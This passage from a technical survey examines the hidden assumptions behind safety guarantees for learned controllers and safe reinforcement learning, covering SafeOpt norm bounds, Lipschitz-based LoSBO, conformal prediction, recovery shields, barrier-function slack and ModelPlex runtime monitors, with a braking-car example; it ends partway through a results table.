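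They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one function with a norm of 10. With β = 2, it broke the safety limit in 2,862 runs. With β set by the correct formula, using the true norm and δ = 0.01, it never did. When they used a norm of 2.5 in the formula, SafeOpt broke the limit in 1,338 runs, although the maximum at that δ should be 1 percent, or 100 runs.

That function was the worst of the 100 they tested. The table shows the results for all 100 as percentages. Performance is the share of the possible improvement over the safety limit that the algorithm achieved.

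| Choice of β | Runs that never started | Violations, average | Violations, worst function | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 1.9 | 3.95 | 28.62 | 88.8 |
| Formula, norm 2.5 | 3.2 | 0.86 | 13.38 | 88.8 |
| Formula, norm 10 (true) | 30.4 | 0 | 0 | 82.5 |
| Formula, norm 20 | 68.3 | 0 | 0 | 76.7 |

With the norm set to 2.5, the average violation rate is below the permitted 1 percent. But the guarantee is supposed to hold for every function whose norm is within the stated bound, and a user with one machine cannot tell whether that machine's function is one that exceeds the permitted rate.

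Assuming a very large norm is impractical. With a norm of 20, twice the true value, about two thirds of the runs never started. A large norm also means that a barrier filter needs more measurements. In the example from the previous section, the filter could guarantee safety at the boundary only if βσ was at most 0.7. If the noise is 0.1 and s is 1, one measurement at that state is enough with β = 2. With a norm of 10, β is about 13.5, and the filter needs four measurements there.

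### When the kernel is wrong

Even a function's true norm is correct only for the kernel used to compute it. Fiedler and colleagues generated functions from a Matérn kernel, which produces rougher functions than the squared exponential kernel, and gave the GP a length scale four times too long. This mistake makes the GP too confident between measurements. It can also make the norm much larger than the value in the formula. For the Matérn-3/2 kernel, a length scale four times too long can multiply the norm by up to eight.

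They report violations in 12.57 percent of all runs, but in only 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43 percent) for the worst function. The worst rate cannot be lower than the average, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. Both are far above 1 percent. Using a squared exponential kernel for Matérn functions made little difference to performance when the length scale was right. In practice, algorithms often adjust the length scale as data arrive, and the theory of how this affects the guarantees is still at an early stage.

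*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) presents these results to control engineers. It reuses the earlier experiments, so it adds no independent evidence. It concludes that nobody can currently ensure that SafeOpt-type algorithms are safe in practice as long as their safety depends on a norm bound. It also describes the assumption that the function belongs to the kernel's space as harmless in most cases, whereas the 2024 paper calls it "stringent and delicate". The bump of width 3.5 supports the 2024 paper's more cautious view, at least for the squared exponential kernel.

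### Treating the error as random

The low average violation rate with a norm of 2.5 suggests a Bayesian reading of the bound. Suppose the unknown error is a random draw from the GP's prior, the distribution that the kernel describes. At any one state, the error then lies within 2σ of the estimate with a probability of about 95 percent, whatever its norm. At a given time, it lies within βσ at all of N states with a probability of at least 1 − δ if β = √(2 ln(N/δ)). For 1,000 states and δ = 0.05, β is about 4.5.

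This reading assumes that the prior correctly describes how likely each possible error is, instead of relying on the norm. A δ of 0.05 then means that the bound may fail for one in twenty systems drawn from the prior. This δ gives little information about a particular car whose error is unusual. Fiedler and colleagues consider this reading unsuitable for strict safety requirements, where the system is fixed and only the measurements are random.

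The two readings cover different functions. With the usual kernels, a function drawn from the prior has an infinite norm with probability 1, so the formula that uses the norm almost never applies to it.

### Limiting the slope instead of the norm

Fiedler and colleagues propose LoSBO, an algorithm whose safety doesn't depend on the norm or the kernel. It assumes a known Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much the function can change per unit of distance, and a known bound E on the measurement noise.

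The safety proof is short. If the algorithm measures y at a setting x, the true value f(x) is at least y − E. At another setting x′, the value can be lower by at most L times the distance between the two, so

f(x′) ≥ y − E − L · d(x, x′)

If the right-hand side is at or above the safety limit, x′ is safe. The algorithm starts with a setting that the user knows to be safe and adds only settings that pass this test, so it is certain, not just likely, to avoid unsafe ones. β now affects only which safe setting the algorithm tries next, so users can tune it freely.

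LoSBO broke no safety limits in the experiments. Only 0.018 percent of its runs never started, and its performance was 90.9 percent, higher than any version of SafeOpt in the table. But the experiments used a value of L calculated from the true function plus 10 percent, and a user who doesn't know the function cannot calculate that.

The same argument can bound the model error in a barrier condition. Suppose the car's nominal model leaves out air resistance, which slows the car by cv², and the engineer knows that c is at most 0.00125 per metre. The slope of this error has magnitude 2cv, so at speeds up to 40 m/s the error changes by at most 0.1 m/s² for each m/s of speed. If the measured error at 20 m/s is −0.5 m/s², with noise of at most 0.1, the error at 25 m/s lies between −1.1 and 0.1. The GP from the previous section, with β = 2, gave a range from −1.9 to 1.3.

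Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, object that L and the noise bound are usually unknown too, and that estimating L is itself delicate. Fiedler and colleagues agree that estimating L doesn't solve the problem, because the measurements would already have to be safe. In the 2025 paper, they suggest deriving L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. An engineer can at least check a slope limit such as L against physics, as with air resistance. But some errors have no useful slope limit. For example, the error in the predicted braking changes almost instantly at the edge of a patch of ice.

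### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak and colleagues instead estimate the norm while the algorithm runs. The norm of the GP's estimate μ tends to approach the true norm from below, so using it directly would make β too small. They therefore train a neural network on artificial functions with known norms to predict the true norm from the GP's estimate and the density of the measurements.

A second step checks this prediction. The algorithm generates q random functions that fit the measurements, then computes a threshold by averaging their norms and adding a margin for the finite number of functions. If the prediction is at least as large as the threshold, it exceeds the true norm with probability at least 1 − δ. In an example with a true norm of 1, the threshold was 5.71 after 5 measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50. If the prediction is still below the threshold when the algorithm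 reaches its maximum number of random functions, the algorithm multiplies the prediction by a safety factor chosen by the user.

The theorem assumes that the true norm is no larger than the average norm of infinitely many such random functions. The probability δ covers only the error from generating a finite number of them, which more computing time would reduce. All the uncertainty about the real system is in the assumption, which Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge some functions violate. For example, a function with a sharp feature between the measurements can have a much larger norm than the random functions.

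In one simulation, SafeOpt and PACSBO were both given settings that were too optimistic for a function with a norm of 2. SafeOpt used a fixed norm of 0.4 and tried unsafe inputs, while PACSBO corrected its estimate and stayed safe. PACSBO also tuned a controller for a real pendulum without a failure, in an experiment that shows 15 samples. These results suggest that an estimate from data is better than an arbitrary guess, but the paper leaves a proof of PACSBO's safety to future work.

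### Neural ensembles

For systems with many state variables, designers often replace the GP with an ensemble, a group of neural networks trained on different samples of the same data, and use the spread of their predictions in place of σ. But the predictions can be close together and all wrong. If all the training data come from a dry road, every network may predict the dry-road deceleration of 8 m/s² on a wet one.

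*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) proves that its method is safe if a bound on the norm of the dynamics is known, a safe backup policy is available, and the true dynamics always lie within βσ of the model's prediction. The implementation uses the spread of an ensemble as σ, but the theorem does not show that this spread meets the last condition. The method kept its accumulated cost within the limit in all the simulated tasks and on a small remote-controlled race car, so the spread was good enough in those cases.

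Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, work out how accurate an ensemble has to be. Their controller learns both the dynamics and the barrier function h. It plans ahead and requires the expected value of h after each step to be at least κ times its current value, with κ between 0 and 1. They prove that on the real system

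expected next h ≥ κh + ν − L_h(ε_μ + ε_q)

Here ν is the amount by which the chosen action exceeds the requirement according to the model, and L_h is the steepest slope of h. The model's average prediction is wrong by at most ε_μ, and it understates the spread of the next state by at most ε_q. The action meets the requirement on the real system if ν is at least L_h(ε_μ + ε_q). For example, if L_h is 1, ε_μ is 0.02 and ε_q is 0.01, a ν of 0.03 is enough.

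The designer must supply ε_μ and ε_q, because the ensemble does not provide them. Training encourages a positive margin only at states and actions the system has already visited. The proposition thus has the same form as a robust barrier condition with a stated error bound.

Kaypak and colleagues tested the controller on three simulated vehicles with two tasks each. After training, it completed 1,000 evaluation episodes for each of the six combinations without a violation. The closest competitor also avoided violations in five combinations, but failed in 10.5 percent of episodes in the sixth. The theoretical bounds on the risk were less informative. In one example episode, the first bound stayed close to 100 percent throughout. A tighter bound on the risk over the next half second was near zero, but over longer periods the bound rose near obstacles. The researchers calculated this tighter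 bound from the true noise distribution, which a designer would not normally know.

### Conformal prediction and a filter that changes its own data

Conformal prediction bounds the next error using only the sizes of past ones. Suppose a designer records 99 prediction errors on data not used to train the model, and sorts them by size. If the next error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, then with probability 0.9 it will be no larger than the 90th smallest recorded error. This method does not require a norm, a slope limit or a correct model, but the data must be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability.

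A safety filter can break this condition by changing the agent's behavior. Suppose the car on the wet road has so far used at most 10 percent of its braking power. The model overestimates full braking by 2 m/s², so all the recorded errors are at most 0.2 m/s². When the car nears the wall, the filter commands full braking, and the error is 2 m/s², ten times the largest recorded value. Ordinary driving is a poor source of data for the filter's bound because the filter intervenes exactly when the situation is not ordinary. The bound also affects later data, since a narrower bound lets the car approach the wall faster, at new speeds and brake settings with different errors. As *Weighted Conformal Clustering* (2026) notes, errors tend to be larger after such a shift, so the bound holds less often than it should.

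*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) calculates how much of the guarantee remains. The method gives each recorded error a weight chosen in advance, for example a higher one for recent errors. In the form given by *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023), the bound holds with probability at least

1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ d_TV(Z, Zⁱ)

Here 1 − α is the target probability, and w̃ᵢ is the weight of recorded point i as a share of the total, with the new point given weight 1. Z is the sequence of recorded points followed by the new one, and Zⁱ is Z with point i and the new point swapped. The total variation distance d_TV measures how much the swap changes the sequence's probability distribution, and it is zero for exchangeable data. If the weighted sum of these distances is 0.2, a 90 percent bound guarantees only 70 percent. For the car, gentle and full braking never overlap, so every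 distance is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing.

Giving old errors less weight also limits the confidence the method can provide. If each error counts ρ times as much as the one after it, the new point's share of the total weight approaches 1 − ρ. Because the method has to treat the new point's error as possibly infinite, it can give a finite bound only for a target probability up to ρ. A designer who wants 99 percent confidence needs a ρ of at least 0.99, so the bound adapts more slowly when the wind or the road changes.

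*Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) uses weighted conformal prediction to protect a drone in wind. A neural network learns the wind's effect during the flight, and a robust barrier condition subtracts the conformal bound on the network's error. The paper acknowledges that exchangeability is too strong an assumption, because successive measurements are correlated and the wind changes. But it states the guarantee as 1 − α, without the term for the coverage lost when the data aren't exchangeable.

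Calculating past errors also requires the true effect of the wind, which is unavailable. One version of the method estimates it from the change in the drone's state between measurements, so its bound depends on the quality of that estimate. The other version uses a theorem to convert errors in the predicted state into errors in the dynamics. The theorem requires Lipschitz constants for the unknown dynamics and for the trajectory, so the designer again needs a slope limit.

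In simulation, Pan and colleagues set a target for the bound to hold 60 percent of the time, because a higher target made the controller too cautious at the start. In the version based on estimated errors, the bound held between 57 and 82 percent of the time, depending on the scenario. Neither version caused a collision, but a bound that fails up to 43 percent of the time cannot explain that by itself. The filter also assumes that the errors in all directions are as harmful as possible at once, which leaves some protection when the bound is too small.

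The real drone used a higher target of 90 percent and kept its distance from two obstacles in a 7.6 m/s wind. This target applies to each prediction separately, so the chance of at least one invalid bound grows over a flight. The δ in the formula for β, by contrast, covers the whole run.

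## Where do guarantees depend on a model without saying so?

Papers on learned safety filters often describe the dynamics as unknown. This usually means only that the filter does not start with the exact equations. The guarantee can still depend on a model in ways that are easy to miss, such as through a safety layer's hand-set margin or the simulator that supplies a robust shield's samples. Two other cases are common in recent work. The designer may have used the equations to build a backup policy and find the states in which it is safe, or the filter may contain a slack variable that lets it keep returning actions when none meets the safety condition.

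As the car with two unlabelled pedals showed, a guarantee of safe exploration requires some prior knowledge of the dynamics. In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) supply this knowledge as a prior model that gives a set of possible next states for each state and action. The set must always contain the true next state. They also prove that the region an agent can safely explore grows only if data from inside it narrow down what can happen outside.

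### A shield that checks the way back

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, offer "a provable safety lower bound for unknown and non-linear continuous dynamical systems". Their agent may take any action from which a simple, trusted controller could still bring the system back to a known safe region. Before each action, the shield goes through four steps:

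1. It uses a GP to predict the next state under the agent's proposed action. The prediction is a normal distribution, and the shield draws an ellipsoid around it.
2. It predicts the following steps as if the backup policy had taken over. Each prediction starts from the whole distribution of the previous one, so the uncertainty carries forward.
3. It checks that every ellipsoid lies inside the safe set and that the last one lies inside an invariant set, which the system never leaves under the backup policy.
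4. If both checks succeed, the agent's action goes ahead. Otherwise the backup policy acts.

An action that passes the check leaves the system with a checked route back. If the agent's next action fails the check, the backup policy follows that route. Each check may be wrong with a small probability εₜ, and the proof adds up these probabilities. With εₜ = 10⁻⁴, a run of 200 steps is safe with probability at least 0.98.

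For the car, the backup policy could be full braking, and the invariant set could contain every parked state. The GP would learn how well the brakes work. The designer would only have to supply the assumption that a parked car stays parked, but the guarantee depends on that assumption. If the car parks on an icy slope and then slides, the check that let it drive there did not account for the slide, because the predictions ended when the car parked.

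Goodall and Belardinelli tested the shield on ten simulated tasks, with five training runs each. At the end of training, the shielded agent violated no constraints in any task. Two older shields that are given the exact dynamics did equally well. Two standard algorithms that use no model and limit violations only on average still broke the constraints, one in eight tasks and the other in nine.

### Where the backup policies came from

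The researchers computed every backup policy by linearising the simulator's dynamics around a resting point, so they used the same dynamics that the GP later had to learn. The invariant sets came from several sources.

| Tasks | What the agent must do | Invariant set |
|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart (two) | keep the pole nearly upright and the cart on its track | computed with a reachability toolbox |
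| Car in a valley (one) | avoid the wall on one side | computed with the same toolbox |
| Point among obstacles (four) | avoid the obstacles | every state, provided that the point can stop in time |
| Point on a road (two) | stay under a speed limit | every speed under the limit |
| Hopping robot (one) | stay upright | an ellipsoid tested in simulation |

For the hopping robot, the researchers enlarged a candidate set step by step and tested each candidate with 256 simulated runs. The theorem requires that the system never leave the set, but even if all 256 runs stay inside, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the chance of leaving is 1.4 percent. The resulting set was tiny compared with the robot's range of motion, so the shield overrode the agent at every step, and the perfect safety record was due to the backup policy. The robot earned exactly 1,000 points, one for each step it stayed upright,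 and nothing for hopping forward.

The argument for the road tasks has a gap. According to the appendix, some action can slow the point down at any permitted speed. But the theorem requires the backup policy itself to keep the speed under the limit, whatever the disturbance. With the figures printed for the simpler road task, the backup policy reduces the speed by only 0.00014 in one step at the limit of 0.01, while a disturbance can add 0.001. Full braking would reduce it by 0.002. The agent still kept to the limit at the end of training, so the code may use other figures, or the shield's predictions may have kept the point slow enough.

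### What the theorem assumes about the learned model

The theorem also requires smooth dynamics, a known bound on the disturbances and known variances for the sensor noise. Its other assumptions concern the GP and include the existence of a valid β. But the algorithm sizes its ellipsoids with a multiplier z from the normal distribution, not with β, so a valid β does not ensure that the ellipsoids are large enough.

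The multiplier z also covers only one limit at one predicted step. The pole tasks have four limits, two for the cart and two for the pole. Over a 20-step prediction, the chances of crossing them could add up to 4 × 20 × 10⁻⁴ = 0.008 per check, while the proof allows for only 10⁻⁴. At 0.008 per check, the bound for a 200-step run would guarantee nothing. The real risk is probably far smaller because most predicted states are not close to a limit, but the proof does not establish this.

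The shield keeps only the mean and covariance of each prediction and assumes that the distribution is normal. The researchers tested this assumption with 5,000 samples for each predicted step. Of the steps they list, 5 of 44 failed in the pole and valley tasks, and 26 of 41 failed in the obstacle tasks. These failures may be harmless, since a test with so many samples detects very small deviations from normality. But the guarantee depends on the extreme tail of the distribution, and 5,000 samples are too few to check it, because a tail with probability 10⁻⁴ would contain only half a sample on average.

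The perfect safety figures are from the end of training. The GPs' first data come from random actions, and the researchers report temporary violations early in training, before the GPs were well calibrated. An agent trained this way on a real machine would commit those violations on the machine itself.

To their credit, Goodall and Belardinelli list the backup policy and its invariant set as an assumption, acknowledge that it gives their method an advantage over the model-free algorithms, and suggest removing the assumption in future work. Their abstract mentions the backup policy but not the model needed to build it.

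Wendl and colleagues require a safe backup policy that satisfies the constraint under every model considered plausible before the agent has collected any data. To train such a policy, the designer needs earlier data or a simulator with a known error bound. Their guarantee limits only the expected total cost of a run, so it does not rule out a violation at any particular step.

### When a filter can relax its own condition

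To keep a CBF filter from running out of solutions, engineers often add a slack variable s ≥ 0, so that the filter minimises

‖u − u₀‖² + ρs², subject to ∇h·(f + gu) + s ≥ −α(h)

The setting ρ determines the penalty on the slack s. A large enough s satisfies the constraint for any action, so the program always has a solution. But Zinage and Bakolas (2025) point out in *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* that this does not guarantee the solution is safe. If the filter needs slack, the action it returns does not meet the original condition.

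The safety guarantee depends on which constraint has slack. *Modified Control Barrier Function for Quadratic Program Based Control Design* (2025) describes a program with a safety condition and a condition that steers the system towards a target. Only the steering condition has slack, so the safety condition stays strict. *V-OCBF* (2025) relaxes the safety condition itself when it conflicts with the actuator limits, and reports that the slack stayed close to zero in its experiments.

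With a squared penalty, a little slack adds almost nothing to the objective, so the filter uses some even when a safe action exists. Suppose the car is 25 m from the wall and moving at 20 m/s. Then h = d − v²/16 is zero, and the condition is 20u + s ≥ 20, where u is the brake setting. If the agent proposes coasting and ρ is 0.01, the objective is smallest at u = 0.8 and s = 4. The filter applies 80 percent of the brakes and h falls at 4 m/s, although the model is exact and full braking is available. With ρ = 1, the filter applies 99.75 percent. A penalty proportional to s instead of s² would produce full braking here at any weight above 0.1.

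*Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) describes another remedy. The filter first calculates how much slack it needs, then chooses an action with that amount fixed, so it cannot accept extra slack in exchange for a smaller correction.

*Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses the size of the slack as a signal for a supervisor, but the filter calculates the slack from its model. In the wet-road example, the slack at the boundary is therefore zero even though the car is leaving the set at 5 m/s.

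### A racing car with less grip

In *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (2026) show how a filter with slack behaves when its model is wrong. They simulate a small racing car on a cluttered track and learn the dynamics, a nominal controller and the barrier function h from data. The filter enforces the actuator limits strictly but allows slack in the barrier conditions.

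To train h, they simulate 22 emergency manoeuvres from each sampled state and label the state safe if at least one keeps the car clear for 1.5 seconds. These simulations use the learned dynamics, so errors in the dynamics can make the labels wrong. The filter then requires h ≥ 0.2 instead of h ≥ 0, because at that threshold the network accepted no held-out state labelled unsafe. But the held-out labels came from the same learned dynamics, so this test measures only how well the network reproduces the labels, not whether they are correct for the car.

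The main test used 200 new track layouts at 4 m/s, with the same friction as in training. The planner crashed or left the track in 12 of them without a filter and in none with the learned filter. A conventional barrier filter, based on a simpler vehicle model that ignores tyre saturation and actuator lag, raised the number to 70, nearly six times as many as with no filter.

They then lowered the simulator's friction on 16 layouts without changing any of the learned components. At 85 percent of the original friction, the planner alone was unsafe on 3 layouts and the filtered car on none. At 70 percent, the planner alone was unsafe on 7 and the filtered car on 1. The filtered car also reached the goal more often, on 13 layouts compared with 10 at 85 percent friction, and on 11 compared with 6 at 70 percent.

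The filter needed slack on 0.16 percent of steps at the original friction, 1.4 percent at 85 percent of that friction and 1.0 percent at 70 percent. Vamsi and colleagues write that the relaxation absorbs the model error. The slack keeps the program solvable, but on those steps the action failed the barrier condition even under the filter's own model. Slack use was also lower at 70 percent friction than at 85, so it does not measure how wrong the model is.

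The filter clearly helped in this test, but 16 layouts are too few to establish a low failure rate. Even with no unsafe layouts, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on that rate is 21 percent. The formal guarantee covers only that a solution exists and that it respects the actuator limits, and the paper states that the state constraints hold only up to the slack. It also reports a failure at 6 m/s, in which the front tyres saturate, the effect of steering on the wall's barrier function changes sign, and the filter steers the car into the wall.

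### Five questions to ask about a guarantee

*Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) uses the term "operational design domain" for the set of assumptions under which a filter's monitor is valid, including the dynamics, the possible disturbances and the perception system. In *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) give a similar list for a cruise-control filter, in a table that marks each premise as assumed, derived or checked. Their filter predicts one step ahead and adds a conformal margin for prediction error. A reader can find most of what its guarantee depends on by asking five questions, which also apply to any other filter.

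- **Who supplied the invariant set?** Nobody did. The filter enforces a gap of 3 m plus 1.5 seconds of travel. The proof assumes that an action preserving this gap exists at every step, but does not show that the brakes can provide one.
- **What does the proof treat as exact?** It assumes that the filter knows the current state. In the experiments, the filter reads it directly from the simulator.
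- **What has a bound, and who set it?** The bound on the prediction error comes from 500 transitions recorded under nominal conditions. The theorem subtracts an allowance for the difference between those conditions and later driving, but the researchers have not estimated its size. The proof also needs a margin 1.8 times the error bound, while the default filter uses the bound itself.
- **When and where did the researchers measure safety?** They ran 2,400 simulated episodes after training, and the adaptive version of the filter was safe in 94.3 percent of them. The theorem's target of 90 percent applies to a single step, and an episode can last 500 steps. The filter also consults a list of eight candidate car models, and each of the four test conditions matches one of them in mass, slope and actuator strength. The main comparison therefore does not show how the filter handles a car that is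 not on the list.
- **Can the filter relax or bypass the constraint?** It can. If no action satisfies the constraints, the car brakes as hard as possible, which may still violate the condition that the theorem requires. The researchers log these violations.

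## Can a filter detect that its model is wrong?

A filter can detect a wrong model by comparing each change in the system's state with the changes that the model allows. If the model doesn't allow an observed change, the safety proof based on that model no longer applies. This check, called runtime monitoring, tests only the most recent step, so it can reveal that a model is wrong but can't confirm that it is correct. It may also detect the error too late to prevent harm.

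### A formula that tests each step

Engineers can derive the test from the model used in the safety proof. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) uses the example of a water tank that must hold between 0 and m litres. The controller picks a net flow f and keeps it for at most ε seconds, during which the level x changes at rate f. The controller may choose any f from −1 to (m − x)/ε, so the tank gains at most m − x litres before the next decision and cannot overflow.

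The method starts from the statement "some run of the model leads from the old values to the new ones". A theorem prover called KeYmaera X rewrites this statement step by step, replacing the differential equation with its solution, until only arithmetic remains. For the tank, with a plus sign marking new values and t⁺ for the time since the decision, the result amounts to two conditions:

- −1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε
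- x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺, with x⁺ ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε

The first condition is the controller monitor, which a filter can check before it carries out an action. The two conditions form the model monitor, which also needs a measurement of the next state. Suppose m is 100, ε is 2, and the controller picks a flow of 0.5 when the tank holds 98 litres. After two seconds the tank should hold 99 litres. If it holds 99.6, no run of the model produces that reading, and a fallback controller takes over. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) compares this arrangement to Simplex, an older design with a similar monitor. Unlike in Simplex, the prover derives the monitor from the verified model, and the monitor checks the physics as well as the controller.

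A monitor that used an exact equation would raise an alarm at every small disturbance, so the designer has to build an error range into the model and prove safety for the whole range. If the real flow may differ from f by up to 0.1 litres per second, the monitor accepts any level from 98.8 to 99.2. An error inside the range raises no alarm, but the safety proof covers it. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose sensors do not reveal the full state.

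### Releasing the agent when the model fails

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) uses both monitors to supervise a learning agent. At every step, its algorithm, Justified Speculative Control, uses the model monitor to check whether the latest transition fits the model. If it does, the agent may choose only actions that pass the controller monitor. Otherwise the agent may choose any action, because a wrong model is not a sound basis for judging which actions are safe.

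The tank shield described earlier also stopped restricting the agent after an unmodelled step. Under Justified Speculative Control, the restrictions return as soon as a transition fits the model again. On the wet road, this can make the filter switch on and off. The filter makes the car brake, but the brakes deliver 6 m/s² instead of 8, and this mismatch lifts the restrictions, so the agent can release the brake pedal. If the agent then coasts, that transition fits the model, because the model is wrong only about the brakes. The restrictions return, and the filter makes the car brake again.

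The safety theorem applies only when the environment responds to every allowed action in a way the model permits. Fulton and Platzer tested this case with a simulated cruise control and Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm. After 100,000 training steps, they ran the learned policy from 12,848 starting states in which a crash was avoidable. Ordinary Q-learning crashed from 10,492 of them. Justified Speculative Control never crashed, but it fell behind and lost the lead car from 12,375 of the starting states and followed it properly from only 473.

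The next experiment broke the model's assumptions by moving the cars 2 units closer together on a random 5 percent of steps. Justified Speculative Control crashed from 5 starting states, compared with 10,561 for ordinary Q-learning. In a variant, the agent also learned to return to behavior that fits the model. At the highest error setting, this reduced crashes from 41 to 34, though no theorem covers any of these results.

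### Keeping several models

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) replaces the single model with a list of candidate models, each with its own safety proof and monitors. After every step, the filter deletes the models that are inconsistent with the observed transition. It allows only actions that are safe under all the remaining models.

Suppose the car's braking deceleration could be 8, 6 or 4 m/s². At 20 m/s, the filter first keeps the car at least 50 m from the wall, the stopping distance with the weakest brakes. Full braking for 0.1 s lowers the speed by 0.8, 0.6 or 0.4 m/s, depending on which candidate is right. If the speed drops by 0.6 m/s, only 6 m/s² remains possible, and the required distance at 20 m/s shrinks to 33.3 m.

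The safety proof assumes that the true model is on the list from the start. The true model is consistent with every transition, so the filter never deletes it, and every action the filter allows is safe under it. But if the brakes deliver 5 m/s², which is not on the list, the speed drops by 0.5 m/s and the filter deletes all three candidates. Every action then counts as safe under "all remaining candidates" because none remain, so the published algorithm stops restricting the agent.

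The filter does not restore candidate models it has deleted, so a car that rules out weak brakes on a dry road will no longer have the right model when it reaches a wet one. For tasks with several stages, Fulton and Platzer restore the full list of candidates at the start of each stage.

The designer produces the list of candidate models in advance, using transformations that change a model and its proof together. For example, one transformation adds a disturbance to the dynamics, and another makes a stationary obstacle move in a circle. The agent can shorten the list faster by choosing actions that are safe under every candidate but would have different results under different candidates. Fulton and Platzer prove that the true model is eventually the only one left, provided that such an action is available in every state for every wrong candidate.

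In a cruise-control simulation, an unknown factor multiplied the car's acceleration. The method caused no crashes in 1,000 training episodes, compared with 204 for Justified Speculative Control. The list of models was assumed to contain the true one, so the experiments don't show how often a designer would manage to include it.

### A simulator that did not match the proof

In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) applied these tools to a published case study in which a neural network drives a car on a simulated highway. They modelled two cars in one lane from the written specification, with braking power and reaction time that can vary within limits. They proved that the controlled car never hits the car ahead if it starts with enough room to stop and every action passes the controller monitor.

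The simulator did not follow its specification. In the supplied configuration, the "brake" command lowers a target speed by 5 m/s instead of applying the brakes. A car driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s therefore responds to "brake" by accelerating to 15 m/s. The researchers trained a new network whose commands set the acceleration directly.

The simulated traffic departed from the model so often that the full model monitor would have switched off Justified Speculative Control in most states. Prebet and colleagues replaced the monitor with a weaker test that checks only whether the current state lies in the control invariant set. They also loosened the test's speed limits because the simulator sometimes produced speeds outside the permitted range.

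In 1,000 test runs, the car ahead braked hard and the controlled car had only the weakest brakes that the specification allows. Every run started inside the invariant set. The network alone crashed in 996 runs, but with either of two filters it crashed in none. One filter replaced rejected actions with a fallback, and the other was Justified Speculative Control with the weaker test.

The full model monitor checks that every transition obeys the model, as the safety proof assumes. The weaker test checks only the car's current state. A car 60 m from a wall at 20 m/s would pass this test even if its brakes had half their modelled strength, because the model requires only 25 m. If the car leaves the invariant set, Justified Speculative Control treats the model as wrong and lifts its restrictions just when the car is in most danger.

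The theorem alone therefore does not guarantee zero crashes in this simulator. The tests show that the controller monitor derived from the model was good enough to prevent crashes from these starting states. With 0 crashes in 1,000 runs, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the crash rate is 0.37 percent, but only for starting states drawn in the same way.

Another network in the study shows how much a crash-free test can miss. Trained with more frequent emergency braking by other cars, it completed 1,000 unfiltered test runs without a crash. The researchers then used a verification tool to search for situations in which the network chose an unsafe action. Simulations from these situations, with the car ahead braking hard, produced 8,713 crashes.

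In 40 of those cases, the car crashed even when it made an emergency stop, although the proof rules this out. The simulator's coarse time step caused these crashes, which disappeared with a finer one. A filter that correctly commanded full braking would not have prevented them.

### Proving safety for a family of models

A list of candidate models has to include one that fits the real system. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead proves safety for a family of models with unknown parts. In one example, a train must stop before a fixed point on the track. Its real acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the commanded acceleration and θ and φ are unknown constants.

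The shield keeps a lower bound on θ and an upper bound on φ, and assumes the weakest braking these bounds allow. The designer proves once that this rule is safe for every value within the bounds. When measurements tighten the bounds, the shield can permit more actions without a new proof. The invariant set must not shrink as the bounds tighten, so any state that counted as safe remains safe.

Suppose the braking car's strongest command is 8 m/s², φ is zero, and θ is at least 0.5. The shield can assume a deceleration of only 4 m/s², so at 20 m/s it must keep the car at least 50 m from the wall. Measuring the deceleration under full braking and dividing by 8 gives an estimate of θ. If the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s² and the designer accepts a one-in-a-million chance of error, an estimate from one measurement needs a margin of 0.30, but an average of 25 needs only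 0.06. If that average is 0.75, the new lower bound on θ is 0.69, and the required distance falls to about 36 m.

Each update uses part of a safety budget, the total probability of error that the designer accepts. When the budget runs out, the shield stops updating its bounds. The agent can learn when to use the budget and how to weight the measurements, but it must do so without seeing the measured values. Otherwise it could keep the favourable measurements and ignore the rest. For the same reason, the shield never reuses a measurement in a later control cycle.

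The unknown part can also be a function, such as the slope of the track at each position. The designer then supplies a limit on how quickly that function can change, like the Lipschitz constants in the section on learned error bounds. Feng and colleagues prefer such explicit limits to a Gaussian process, whose assumptions they consider nearly impossible to validate by experiment.

They prove that all states stay safe with a probability of at least 1 minus the budget, if the environment is compatible with the shield. Compatibility has two main conditions:

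- For some fixed values of the unknowns that meet the designer's assumptions, the model permits every transition that can follow an allowed action.
- The sensor readings follow the stated formula, with independent noise from the stated distribution.

The system must also start in the invariant set with valid bounds. The shield estimates the unknowns within a family of models, but the published algorithm does not test whether that family fits the system. If the road changes from dry to wet, θ is no longer constant. The lower bound on θ from the dry stretch becomes false, and the algorithm never loosens it.

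The experiments compared three agents over three training runs each. All three could use the inferred bounds as information, but only the adaptive shield used them to relax its restrictions. The table shows the average reward after training and the unshielded agent's average number of crashes during training.

| Task | Reward, no shield | Reward, adaptive shield | Reward, fixed shield | Training crashes, no shield |
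|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 111 |
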